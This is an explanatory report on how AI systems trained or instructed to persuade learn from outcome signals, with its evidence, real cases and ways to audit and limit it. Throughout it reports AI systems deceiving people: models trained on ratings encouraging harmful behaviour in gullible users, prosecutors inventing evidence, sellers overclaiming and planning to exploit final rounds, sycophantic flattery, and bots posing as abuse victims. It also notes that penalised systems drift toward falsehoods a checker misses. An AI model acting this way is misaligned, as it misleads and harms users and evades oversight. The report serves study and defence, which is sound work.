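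In another setting, users talked to the model as they might to a therapist, about problems such as drug use or violent urges. The researchers made 2% of these users "gameable", meaning these users gave good ratings when the model encouraged the harmful behaviour. The other 98% preferred sensible advice. After training, the model encouraged harmful behaviour in the gameable users and still gave the rest appropriate advice.

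A minority this small can shape the policy because the model can treat it differently without lowering the majority's ratings. Suppose encouragement earns one point more than sensible advice from a gameable user and one point less from anyone else. Encouraging everyone would lower the average rating by 0.96 points, but encouraging only the gameable 2% would raise it by 0.02. The model could tell the groups apart because each conversation began with some background on the user. The effect persisted when this background no longer described the gameable users as gullible.

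Averages can easily miss behaviour like this. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original. Removing harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings, but in the booking task it led the model to talk users out of booking instead of lying to them.

Williams and colleagues wrote the simulated users' preferences themselves, so their experiment shows what training does when such users exist, but not how common they are. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour from the ratings.

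### Rewarding belief alone

Later work rewarded persuasion itself and found larger effects than El and Zou had. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used Old Bailey trials, as Cheng, Shen and colleagues had. A model playing the prosecutor received a fixed list of evidence and had three turns to convince a simulated juror that the defendant was guilty. Its reward was essentially the change in the juror's belief. The fixed list makes invented evidence much easier to identify than in an open-ended argument.

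Before training, the model Qwen3-4B raised a sceptical juror's belief in guilt by an average of 49 percentage points from a starting point of 10%. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the average increase was 86 points, and the model's invented claims had risen from about one per trial to more than six. The model invented evidence in 73% of trials after training against a neutral juror, and in nearly all trials after training against the sceptical one. Training also made it invent more when it played a house seller or a nutritionist, roles it had not trained for.

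Some of these invented claims may have been mistakes rather than lies. As training went on, the models became worse at recognising that such a claim was not in the evidence, especially when asked in the middle of a trial. But when Wei and colleagues trained them to spot invented claims almost perfectly, the models still used about as many harmful tactics as before.

Across 8,800 simulated trials, misrepresentation, pressure on the juror to change belief and false evidence were among the tactics most strongly associated with success, but honest tactics such as logical argument were also associated with it. The reward did not distinguish between these tactics, so training could reinforce whichever one the model found most easily. Instructions that listed the forbidden tactics reduced their use at first, but the effect faded during training. Deducting points for each use of a forbidden tactic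 cut the number of uses by more than half, but made the model considerably less persuasive.

### A flattering update to ChatGPT

Ratings from real people contributed to a similar problem in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

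OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited flattery. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, and the company thought they had probably added to the flattery. Because OpenAI made several changes at once and published no experiment that separates their effects, nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed.

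The tests before release had the same gap as the training signal. A small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, and it did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and went ahead because of the users' response. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the matter, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

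The company also admitted in that statement that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time, according to the extract in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its community forum. The imaginary charity makes the same mistake when it counts only same-day donations. GPT-4o was not trying to win anyone over to a cause, though, so the case is evidence about learning from approval and only indirectly about learning to persuade.

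### How far the experiments can be trusted

Apart from the GPT-4o case, all of this evidence comes from simulated audiences, which can reward things that people would not. El and Zou checked this by showing people 49 pairs of sales pitches, one from the original model and one from a trained version. People preferred the trained version's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, very close to the 55.9% in the simulation. Only 38 people made these choices, so the result is less certain than it would be with 925 independent choices. Nobody tested whether the misleading pitches were the ones people preferred, or whether buyers would have minded afterwards.

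In some markets the simulation may be close to reality, because AI systems now choose products and services for people. A model that learns to mislead other models in simulation is then learning to mislead the kind of audience it will face in those markets.

Another worry is that these studies also used language models to decide what counted as harmful. El and Zou compared their judge with human labels on 100 messages and found agreement on 88. The judge had flagged half of the sample, so the check gives little information about how many harmful messages it missed among the great majority it passed. Wei and colleagues used the same model as juror and judge.

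In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) relied much less on a model's judgement. They ran 20 real software tools that collect data from Amazon or Instagram to see what information each could deliver. AI sellers then wrote short descriptions of the tools, and AI buyers chose among the tools using only those descriptions. A language model listed the types of data each description promised, and the researchers compared the list with what the tool had actually returned. A second model from another company agreed with at least 97% of the first model's decisions.

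This experiment is also partial evidence against the objection that only small models misbehave. The sellers ran on five commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers did not train the models. They instructed the sellers only to get the tool selected more often, and did not mention honesty. Before each of 19 rounds, every seller saw how often buyers had chosen each tool and could rewrite its own tool's description.

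| Amazon tools | Types of data falsely promised per description | Buyers' success |
|---|---|---|
| Original descriptions | 0.4 | 87–89% |
| Four of the seller models, at the end | 0.9 to 1.6 | At most 7 points lower, and often higher |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, at the end | 5.6 | 29–31% |

All five models promised more than their tools could deliver, but only Gemini 3.8 Flash exaggerated enough to ruin the market. Its sellers copied one another until their descriptions were nearly alike, and buyers mostly took the first tool listed. Buyers choosing at random would have succeeded 28% of the time. When Tang and colleagues added a sentence telling these sellers to claim only what their tools returned, the exaggeration became mild. Capable models therefore do overclaim under competition, though to very different degrees. None of these results shows how training on the sales figures would have changed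 them.

A more fundamental objection is that a system may not need to lie, because honest information often persuades best. Akbulut and colleagues found that manipulative cues did not consistently predict success, and in the levers study, extra falsehoods did not make a model more persuasive. But persuasive models in that study became less accurate anyway. A system can also run out of honest material. The prosecutor in Wei and colleagues' study had only a short list of evidence, and inventing more was one of the few ways to add to it. Deception is therefore less of a risk when an operator has plenty of good evidence than when its case is weak.

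Systems can also mislead people without saying anything false. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports that models instructed to steer shoppers towards sponsored books used superlatives and emotional language 96 percentage points more often for those books than for the others. They added warnings or caveats 55 points more often to the books that weren't sponsored. Fabrication was only 3 points more common for sponsored books, so a count of false claims would have missed most of the difference in how the models presented the books.

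### When honesty pays

The charity example suggests a condition under which training should favour the truth. Let g be what a lie gains if nobody discovers it, L the loss if everybody does, and q the share of that loss that reaches the outcome signal. Honesty earns the higher reward when

qL > g

For the charity, g is £300 and L is £1,800, which gives the threshold of one in six.

Repeated dealings raise L, because a person who feels cheated can take future business elsewhere. This works poorly when the relationship is about to end. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o played both sellers and buyers in a market with public ratings. When the researchers asked the sellers about their plans, every seller showed an intention to exploit the final rounds. Human sellers behave similarly. A 2010 study of eBay by Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu,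 which Lei and colleagues cite, found a 44% rise in negative feedback before sellers left the site.

Letting buyers check claims raises q, particularly if the seller has money at stake. In the simulated market, an honest sale of a good product earned $4, while selling a poor product as a good one earned $6. In another version, sellers could back a claim with an $8 deposit, which they lost if a buyer paid $1 to challenge the claim and proved it false. A successful challenge turned the $6 profit into a $2 loss. If a share c of cheated buyers challenge the claim, lying earns 6 − 8c dollars on average, so it is less profitable than honesty once c exceeds a quarter.

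With deposits available, deceptive sales fell from about 46 per run to 14, although total sales rose. Each figure is an average of only five runs. Deposits made little difference when the researchers told sellers they were in a price war, with 8 deceptive sales per run with deposits compared with 10 under ratings alone.

The economics of "cheap talk" explains why checking matters. If any seller can make a claim and nobody can check it, every seller has a reason to make it, so buyers learn nothing from it. If sellers can prove their claims, the best one gains by doing so. Buyers then think less of those who stay silent, which gives the next best seller a reason to offer proof too. Tang and colleagues suggest that a marketplace could publish its own records of what each tool delivers. No such record exists for many persuasive claims, such as a forecast of how a policy will affect wages.

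Complaints can help even when the operator or platform never learns the truth. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, simulated a market in which AI sellers invented features for real products. With a fixed instruction to be honest, between 63% and 80% of the features they added under competitive pressure were still false. The researchers then reduced each seller's reputation, and with it the seller's sales, by

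c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

where D is the share of customers who complain, r is the seller's current reputation from 0 to 1, and c sets the strength of the penalty. The threshold τ is 7.5%, because about 5% of satisfied customers complain by mistake. With λ at about 3.6, the penalty is heavier for trusted sellers, whose customers are less likely to notice a false claim.

The penalty protected buyers by taking sales away from dishonest sellers, and honest sellers lost nothing. But on its own it barely changed what the AI sellers wrote. They became more honest only when the software also gave them a note, after their reputation fell, suggesting that they reconsider what might have caused the drop. Keeping that note in view for the rest of the run cut the share of added features that were false by about 60 percentage points for the two worst models and by 17 and 34 points for the other two.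 These sellers did not learn through training. A system that trained on its sales might not need the reminder, but it would have to link a fall in sales to a claim it had made several rounds earlier.

The threshold also allows some lying. If 30% of misled customers complain, a seller could keep a tenth of its added claims false and stay at 7.5%. If misled customers complain no more often than satisfied ones, no penalty based on complaints can separate liars from honest sellers. Political persuasion may be close to this case, since people in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments could hardly tell which persuaders were making false claims. A campaign that talks to each voter once also has no repeat business to lose, so optimising its system to change opinions would do almost nothing to favour true claims over false ones.

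## What has happened outside experiments

Companies, campaigns and criminals already use AI to persuade people outside experiments. How useful each case is as evidence depends on whether the system held conversations, whether it learned from their outcomes, and whether anyone measured its effect against a comparison group.

| Case | Held conversations | Learned from outcomes | Effect measured |
|---|---|---|---|
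| Meta's ad-writing model | No | Yes, in one round of training on past clicks | Yes, in a randomised trial |
| AI text messages in US campaigns, 2026 | Yes, with people who replied | Partly, since campaigns used voters' replies to shape later messages | No, only replies counted |
| Undisclosed AI comments on Reddit | Yes, in public threads | Unclear | Only a ranking against human commenters |
| A romance scam run from Cambodia | Yes, alongside human staff | Staff tracked results | Only the scammers' own figures |
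| A network of fake accounts in Malaysia | No, it posted and boosted content | Dashboards tracked likes and views | None on real people |

None of these clearly meets all three conditions, but an older case comes closer. The Chinese lender that Choi and colleagues studied used software to phone borrowers, compared new versions with old ones in randomised tests, and judged them by repayments.

### An ad writer trained on clicks

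*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a model that Meta trained to write ads that more people click. An advertiser types an ad, the model suggests other wordings, and the advertiser chooses up to five versions to run. Facebook then shows the versions that perform best more often.

Advertisers had long tested several texts with the same picture and the same target audience, so Meta already had many pairs of ads that differed only in their wording. The researchers marked the text with the higher click rate as the winner of each pair and trained a reward model to pick winners. They also tried predicting click rates directly, but that model was worse at ranking similar texts. They then used reinforcement learning to maximise

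E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) − α × length(y)

where x is the advertiser's text, y is the new version and r is the reward model's score. The first two terms are the usual reward and the penalty for drifting from the original model. The third takes points off for length, because the model tended to write ads that were too long.

For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama, which was trained on ad outcomes, or a model trained only to imitate selected ads. The click rate was about 3.3% with AdLlama and 3.1% with the other model, a relative gain of 6.7%. The 95% interval for that gain runs from about 0.7% to 13%, so training on outcomes probably helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

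Some of that gain may come from Facebook having more versions to choose from, rather than from better writing. Advertisers with AdLlama ran an average of 19.9 versions, compared with 16.8 in the other group, although they created no more ads. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions. But the best of several versions is likely to beat the average, so having more of them could improve results even if the typical version is no better.

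The model was trained on clicks because purchases are too rare to give a clear signal. It was trained only once, on old ads, and not on the results of the ads it had helped to write. Jiang and colleagues propose feeding those results back, and suggest the same method for customer-service agents, with satisfaction scores or resolved cases as the reward. That would bring the system much closer to the imaginary charity's learning loop.

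### Texting voters

In the 2026 midterm elections, some American campaigns used language models to text voters. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), the models use campaign-approved material, can hold thousands of conversations a day, and record what voters care about. Some also try to change voters' minds. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* explains that a person usually writes the first message and the AI takes over if the voter replies. One vendor, Convos, had worked with 10 campaigns the year before and was aiming for more than 100.

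Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate Chris Taylor used Convos to text 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. Just over 10,000 of them, or about 0.9%, responded, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Deseret News (2026) reports that Convos trained its software partly on election details that voters had asked about, which suggests that the software learned to some extent from the conversations. Taylor won easily, but that is not evidence that the texts worked.

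Vendors' figures can be hard to reconcile. A partner at the texting firm Vector Political told NPR that 5–10% of people respond and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts. Yet the firm had sent 2.5 million texts and held between 20,000 and 30,000 conversations, or about one conversation for every 100 texts. These figures are compatible only if the firm texts each person several times or leaves the shortest exchanges out of its count of conversations.

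One midterm campaign reported a response rate of 1.7%, with 10–20% of those who responded staying engaged for an hour or more. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites these figures from CBS. A campaign with the same rates that texted a million people would get:

| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Received a text | 1,000,000 |
| Replied | 17,000 |
| Had a long conversation | 1,700 to 3,400 |

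This leaves very little data for learning how to persuade. If the campaign splits the long conversations between two strategies and everyone rates their opinion afterwards, the smallest difference it can reliably detect is about 2.4 to 3.4 points on a 100-point scale. Strategies in the levers study often differed by one or two points. Detecting a 1-point difference takes 19,600 conversations, so the campaign would have to text between 6 and 12 million people. If it relied on a later survey that 9% answered, as in Obama's 2012 campaign, it would have to text between 64 and 128 million.

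Learning how to get a reply is far easier than learning how to change minds, because every text sent shows whether its opening drew a reply. Distinguishing an opening message with a 1.7% response rate from one with 1.9% takes about 69,000 people per message, so a million texts are enough to compare 14 openings. A system trained on these results would get better at starting conversations long before it got better at changing minds. The openings that draw the most replies may be provocative ones, since the response rate includes angry replies as well as interested ones.

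Measuring the effect on votes would be harder still. If the conversation raised support by 5 percentage points among the 17,000 people who reply, the average effect across everyone who received a text would be less than 0.1 points. Detecting that by comparing them with voters who received no text would require more than five million people in each group. The campaign could instead randomly assign people who reply to receive either persuasion or neutral answers. With 17,000 people, this could detect an effect of about 2 points if they all said how they would vote. But the campaign would lose half of its persuasive conversations, which it has little reason to accept a month before an election.

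One fundraising campaign sent nearly 71,000 texts and received 115 donations, or about one for every 600 texts, with a 2% response rate, according to figures that vendors supplied to CMOtech, a marketing news site. Fewer than 1% of people opted out, but that could be as many as 700 people, about six times the number of donations. Without a control group, nobody can tell how many of the donors would have given anyway.

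Jessica Alter of the nonprofit Tech for Campaigns said that political texting worked until campaigns overused it. A woman in Cleveland told NPR that she sometimes gets five political texts a day and feels "super, super annoyed" by them.

Many voters have begun to ignore campaign texts, according to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*. Each campaign gains by sending one more message, but all of them then face a less responsive audience, much as the rival charities did.

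### An undisclosed test on Reddit

In 2025, University of Zurich researchers tested AI persuasion on users of ChangeMyView, a Reddit debating forum, without their knowledge. Accounts running on GPT-4o replied to users' posts. Linch reports that the accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of the forum's users. In an earlier OpenAI test, contractors rated the same model's written arguments at about the 78th percentile.

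The two percentiles measure different things, because the contractors judged the quality of arguments while the forum's users reported whether their own minds had changed. Neither measures how large the effect was compared with no reply. The forum's users had also asked strangers to argue with them, which gave the AI a willing audience that campaigns struggle to get.

Some accounts lied about who they were, posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. It isn't clear that this helped. In Chen and colleagues' data from the same forum, appeals to expertise or personal experience worked better on language models than on people.

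The main ethical objection is that nobody on the forum had agreed to take part. A person who confides in a supposed abuse survivor may be hurt to learn that software wrote the replies, and other members have more reason to doubt later personal stories. The researchers abandoned the study after a backlash. Linch calls the study unethical but thinks the deception makes it a more realistic test, because people who use AI persuasion for illegitimate ends will lie too. But realism doesn't always require this much secrecy. Velez and colleagues exposed participants to a covertly persuasive chatbot after telling them that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive content.

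### Fraud and covert campaigns

Success in fraud is easy to measure, because the victim either pays or doesn't. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, very likely run from Cambodia, that targeted young men in Indonesia. Social media ads led them to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. Human staff and automated messages then continued the conversation and pressed them for increasingly large payments.

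The scammers used ChatGPT to track the performance of their departments and to write daily reports on how much they expected to take from each victim. A learning loop needs records like these, but OpenAI describes managers using them, not a model training on them. The scammers' messages suggest that they dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and took thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI couldn't verify either figure.

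Political operations have a much worse signal to optimise for. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a commercial platform that ran about a thousand fake accounts on X, mainly to influence politics in Malaysia. Its dashboards tracked likes and views that the fake accounts themselves had generated, and the figures for one official were in the millions. Customers could set how many artificial views a target should receive. An optimiser trained on those numbers would learn to produce views, whether or not any real person was watching. Schroeder and colleagues had identified this problem as an obstacle for swarms in general.

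Investigators often grade such campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories for how far an operation spreads. Anthropic put the Malaysian platform in category two because it was active on several platforms but showed no sign of reaching genuine communities. Three linked Iranian operations and a fake-news operation in Bangladesh reached category three. The Bangladeshi operation produced at least 300 false stories, but Anthropic found no evidence that they reached an audience beyond the accounts that posted them. Tadepalli notes that none of the five operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject, from 2024, scored above two.

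Distribution seems to matter more than the text. OpenAI found that some posts from a Russian-linked operation received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none, and thinks the accounts' popularity was a likely reason. Anthropic found people at Russian state media using Claude to write material for channels that already had an audience, and some of it aired.

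One covert operation did involve persuasive conversations. A China-based user had Claude help try to recruit people in Syria, in an Arabic dialect the user didn't speak. Claude translated replies as they arrived and suggested what to say next, but refused several of the most severe requests. Anthropic doesn't report whether anyone was persuaded. An operation like this, with a few carefully chosen targets, gains little from comparing strategies across thousands of people, but each success could matter far more than changing one person's vote.

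### The attention argument

Simon argues that persuasiveness is the "easy" part and that getting people's attention is harder. Tadepalli makes the same case by pointing out that participants in the experiments have agreed to read long messages from a source they tend to trust, while a canvasser has to keep a stranger from closing the door. Linch gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world impact than to the laboratory results, and places current AI between an average person and an average professional. That estimate covers skills beyond conversation, such as building relationships and mass persuasion, so it doesn't contradict AI's lead over canvassers in a text chat.

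The argument comes down to a product:

votes gained = people approached × share who engage × effect on those who engage

If long conversations won over 10% of the people who had them, a generous assumption outside a laboratory, a million texts would gain 170 to 340 votes, plus a few from shorter exchanges. A message that all million people read would gain about as many votes if it won over 0.02% to 0.03% of them.

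Zhongren Chen and colleagues, whom Simon cites, estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. A campaign with $1 million would therefore persuade between 13,000 and 21,000 voters instead of 10,000. The saving is useful but small, given how much less an AI conversation costs than an hour of a canvasser's time.

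If each text cost 3 cents, a price invented for illustration, a million texts would cost $30,000, or between $88 and $176 for each vote in the example. Almost all of that money would go on texts that nobody answers, so making the conversations free would barely change the total. Doubling either the response rate or the persuasive effect would halve the cost per vote, but the campaign has far more data on replies than on changes of mind.

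Scarce attention limits fraud less than it limits political campaigns, because each success is worth more. If one in 10,000 people approached is persuaded, a campaign that values a vote at $100 gains an average of 1 cent per person, while a scam that takes $5,000 from each victim gains 50 cents. A scam can therefore be worthwhile at response rates too low for a campaign.

### What elections and exposed operations can show

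Tadepalli also looks for signs of AI persuasion in the midterm results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, about 90% of it on the Republican side. If the ads had changed many minds late in the race, Republicans should have beaten their polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

This is weak evidence about persuasive conversations. Most of that money bought ads, which AI can make cheaper without making them more persuasive. Polls can also be wrong for many reasons, such as who answers them and who turns out to vote. If AI had gained Republicans one point while other errors favoured Democrats by five, the result would look the same. The texting campaign in the example would gain at most 0.03 percentage points among the people it texted, which no poll could detect. The results are evidence against the idea that AI decided the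 midterms by a wide margin for the side that spent most on it, but few researchers' estimates would have predicted that.

Reports of failed covert campaigns have a different weakness, because they include only operations that somebody caught. Suppose 100 clumsy operations and 20 effective ones are running, and investigators find half of the clumsy ones but only one of the effective ones. Effective operations would make up 2% of known cases but 17% of all operations. AI companies also have a limited view of an operation that runs models on its own computers. OpenAI found signs that a Chinese operation with at least hundreds of staff used locally run models, and that it went ahead with a campaign against Japan's prime minister after ChatGPT had refused to help plan it.

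Tadepalli doubts that anonymous bot accounts on social media change anyone's mind, and points out that they are easy to spot. But a reader can't count the accounts that passed as human. Investigators therefore can't infer from the failures they have found how common successful covert campaigns are, or whether any exist.

### Assistants that people already consult

The attention argument applies least to chatbots that people open by choice. WTOP's *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* (2026) reports that campaign workers used to hear voters at the door ask about something they had seen on social media, and now hear them cite ChatGPT. Higher Ground Labs' *A debrief from Higher Ground’s California Primary AI Debrief, June 24, 2026* (2026) reports that, for the first time, a sizeable number of voters used chatbots for help with their ballots in California's 2026 primary, where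 one voter faced 61 candidates for governor.

Conversations about elections are still a small share of all conversations with chatbots. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, in which about 0.51% concerned elections or voting and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. If election conversations were spread evenly across users, a person who had 80 conversations over eight weeks would have about a one-in-three chance of having at least one about elections. But these conversations are probably concentrated among people who follow politics closely, whose views tend to be harder to change.

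A chatbot can also hold people's attention without often raising a particular argument. In the eight-week experiment, the stealth chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. Velez and colleagues estimated the effect on the people it reached by dividing the average effect, 0.034 standard deviations, by the 51-percentage-point increase in the share of people who heard the argument. The result was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation. The passages that named basic income had a median length of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the openly persuasive one. People whose earlier chats had offered more openings heard the argument more than twice as often, but their views moved no further.

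An operator could make a chatbot persuade more aggressively, but users might notice. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and news outlets quickly reported it. Users in the experiment found even the restrained chatbot slightly more biased than the ordinary one, by 0.12 standard deviations, and were less willing to keep using it, by 0.11. They didn't use it measurably less during the study, however, so a loss of business is still only a prediction.

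Scale could still make a small effect important. On the yes-or-no version of the question, the stealth chatbot gained 1 percentage point, equivalent to 10,000 votes per million users, with an interval from a loss of 16,000 votes to a gain of 37,000. The earlier example gained a few hundred votes per million texts. The researchers chose an issue on which opinions should be easy to move and paid people to use the chatbot, so the effect in an election might well be smaller. But they changed only the chatbot's instructions, and training it on outcomes might have produced a larger effect.

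Campaigns don't control these assistants, but they are trying to influence the answers. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study that advised candidates to state their positions more clearly online, because chatbots draw on campaign websites, party platforms and YouTube interviews. This work avoids the shortage of data that hampers texting, because a campaign can ask a chatbot the same question thousands of times and see how the answers change without waiting for voters to reply. The campaign can learn how to change the chatbot's answers this way, but it would still need data from voters to find out whether those answers persuade them.

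## Detecting and limiting optimised persuasion

When someone complains that a chatbot pressed too hard for a donation, an investigator can read the conversation and judge it. Optimisation is harder to detect, because a single conversation doesn't show how the system came to say what it did. Suppose that in 3% of conversations with people under 70 and 6% of those with older people, the imaginary charity's system says that an appeal closes that night. This is true, so every transcript looks acceptable. But the system may have learned, over many thousands of conversations, that older people give more when hurried. By the sample-size formula, an investigator would have to compare about 750 transcripts from each age group to detect the difference reliably.

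If 0.5% of conversations contain a lie, an investigator who reads 600 at random has a 95% chance of seeing at least one. But the transcript doesn't show whether the lie was a stray mistake or a tactic that training has reinforced.

### What an auditor would need

| Record | What an auditor could learn from it |
|---|---|
| The outcome signal | What the system is learning to produce, and what it ignores, such as refunds |
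| A log of experiments, with the probability of each strategy for each person | Whether a tactic caused an outcome or merely went to people who would have reacted that way anyway |
| Dated copies of the policy | Whether a behaviour became more common as the system learned |
| Results by group | Whether some people get worse treatment, and what it costs them |

The probabilities matter because a learning system doesn't use its tactics evenly. Suppose it has talked to 1,000 older and 1,000 younger people, and used an urgent appeal with 80% of the older group and 20% of the younger. Of those who heard it, 10% of the older people complained and 2% of the younger. That makes 84 complaints from 1,000 urgent appeals, or 8.4%. To estimate the rate if everyone had heard the appeal, an auditor divides each complaint by the probability that the person would hear it:

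(80/0.8 + 4/0.2) / 2,000 = 6%

The other 2.4 percentage points come from the system's choice of whom to hurry. Without the log, the auditor couldn't separate the two.

An auditor who has dated copies of the policy can give an old version and a new one the same messages and compare their replies. Software can do much of the reading. Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to search replies for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. The search found at least one cue in 8.8% of replies by a model that had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate. Detecting a rise from 8.8% to 10% would take about 9,300 replies from each version, and the charity's system writes that many in a few hours. The researchers had checked this method only on conversations about public policy, so an auditor would have to check it again for fundraising.

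Different organisations may hold these records. A company that hosts the model can see the charity's instructions and every reply, but the charity holds the donation records. If the charity runs the model on its own computers, the AI company sees none of these records. An auditor would therefore usually need access to the operator's records.

Breaking results down by group also requires sensitive information, such as people's ethnicity or politics. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the European Union's main AI law, shows a new article that permits but doesn't require organisations to process such data to detect certain biases. The article specifically mentions cases "where data outputs influence inputs for future operations", which fairly describes a learning loop.

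### What outsiders can infer

Researchers without any of these records can still look for accounts that behave too much alike. Suppose 20 links are going round a community, and each of 1,000 accounts has an independent 5% chance of posting each link. Of the nearly 500,000 pairs of accounts, about nine would share three or more links by chance. The chance that even one pair shares five or more is less than one in a thousand, so several such pairs would be strong evidence that the accounts aren't independent.

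Real people also coordinate their posts. Members of a tenants' group, for example, may all post the same five links because an organiser emailed them. Schroeder and colleagues consider it hard to tell malicious coordination from genuine grassroots activity, and expect AI agents that vary their language and timing to weaken the older detection methods. They propose continuous monitoring by platforms, public audits of the detectors, and access to data for independent researchers.

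Accounts can be clearly coordinated without being run by a system that learns. A sign of learning would be that the accounts post many versions of a message, then all shift towards the versions that drew the most replies. This would be suggestive at best, because people also copy popular posts.

Private chats leave no publicly visible pattern, but outsiders can collect transcripts from volunteers or run their own conversations using test profiles that differ only in age. With about 750 profiles per group, they could detect the charity's unequal use of urgency. They couldn't tell whether it came from the charity's instructions, the original model or the learning loop.

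### Acting on the cycle

| Measure | Where it acts | Who would have to apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting outcome signals | Learning loop | Whoever holds the outcomes |
| Penalising false claims in the reward | Learning loop | Whoever trains the policy |
| Measuring delayed regret | Learning loop | The operator, or an outside surveyor |
| Limiting message speed and length | Conversation loop | The platform or the model's host |
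| Limiting repeated contact | Audience loop | Platforms, across all operators |
| Verifying accounts | Audience loop | Platforms |
| Labelling AI | Conversation loop | The operator or the model's developer |

A platform that holds the outcomes a system learns from could slow the learning by adding random noise to them or releasing them late. Noise does little against a large system. If the noise is as large as the natural variation in ratings, a test for a 1-point difference takes 39,200 conversations instead of 19,600, and a system that holds 100,000 a day still finishes in under ten hours. A small group with 500 conversations a day would need 78 days instead of 39. Delay slows a large system more than noise does. If results arrive four weeks late, a campaign can learn from at most two rounds of tests in the nine weeks before an election, although it can test many strategies in each round.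 Neither method works when the operator collects the outcomes directly, as a charity does with donations.

Penalising false claims changes what the system learns from outcomes without changing the outcomes themselves. In the levers study, each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 percentage points more persuasion. Suppose an automated fact-checker flags 70% of false claims and mistakenly flags 5% of true ones, and each flagged claim reduces the reward by c percentage points. On average, a true claim then adds 0.30 − 0.05c to the reward and a false one adds 0.30 − 0.70c. A wide range of penalties, from a c of about 0.43 up to 6, would therefore discourage false claims while still rewarding true ones.

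If training penalised the false claims that a checker catches, it would favour the ones the checker misses. If the checker catches only 5% of those, no penalty can separate them from true claims, so someone has to keep testing the checker on the system's latest claims. The penalty also doesn't stop the system from selecting true facts that support only one side. And an operator may not want the penalty, because Wei and colleagues found that deducting points for harmful tactics made their model considerably less persuasive.

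An operator could capture some of what a fact-checker misses by asking donors a month later whether they would make the same choice again, and subtracting regret from the reward. Suppose 9% of people give and 9% of donors answer the survey. The charity would need about 690 answers per policy to distinguish a 10% regret rate from a 15% one. That takes about 85,000 conversations per policy, or eight or nine days of its traffic, plus the month's wait. This is practical for a large operator. The survey would miss donors who never discover that the system misled them, and people whose values the system has changed so much that they now approve.

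Limits on speed and length have better evidence, since restricting an AI to a human debater's pace and message length cut its persuasive effect to the debater's level. A platform can enforce such limits without judging whether anything is true. But the system would still learn which 55-word messages work best, and it could carry on thousands of other conversations during a 90-second wait between messages.

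A cap on repeated contact can backfire. The charity's urgent appeal did better than its plain account at first contact but fell behind once the same people heard it again. With a cap of one contact per person, the urgent appeal wins because the charity never has to approach people it has already worn out. A cap also removes the repeat dealings that can make honesty worthwhile. It makes more sense where repetition itself causes the harm, as with attachment to a companion chatbot.

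Account checks counter false consensus by making many personas expensive to run. Schroeder and colleagues suggest cryptographic proofs of identity, periodic re-checks and small subscription fees. At £5 a month each, a thousand fake accounts would cost £5,000 a month, which a government could easily afford but a small-time scammer might not. These checks can seriously harm honest users. Millions of people have no identity documents, biometric checks endanger privacy, and dissidents may need anonymity to speak safely, so the researchers want platforms to let verified people post anonymously. Account checks also don't affect a chatbot that operates openly under its owner's name.

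### Whether labels help

One possible safeguard, telling people that they are dealing with AI, made no clear difference in one large test. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which people read policy messages labelled as written by AI, labelled as written by a human, or not labelled. The messages moved opinion by an average of 9.74 percentage points. Of the people who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far people's views moved, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they meant to share it.

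Earlier results were mixed. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one experiment in which people judged arguments labelled as AI-written less persuasive than identical ones labelled as human. In another, people preferred vaccine messages that seemed to come from human authorities. In a third, a label made the source of some advice seem less competent but didn't change people's intention to use the advice. The results may differ partly because people can rate an argument lower because of its source and still be persuaded by it.

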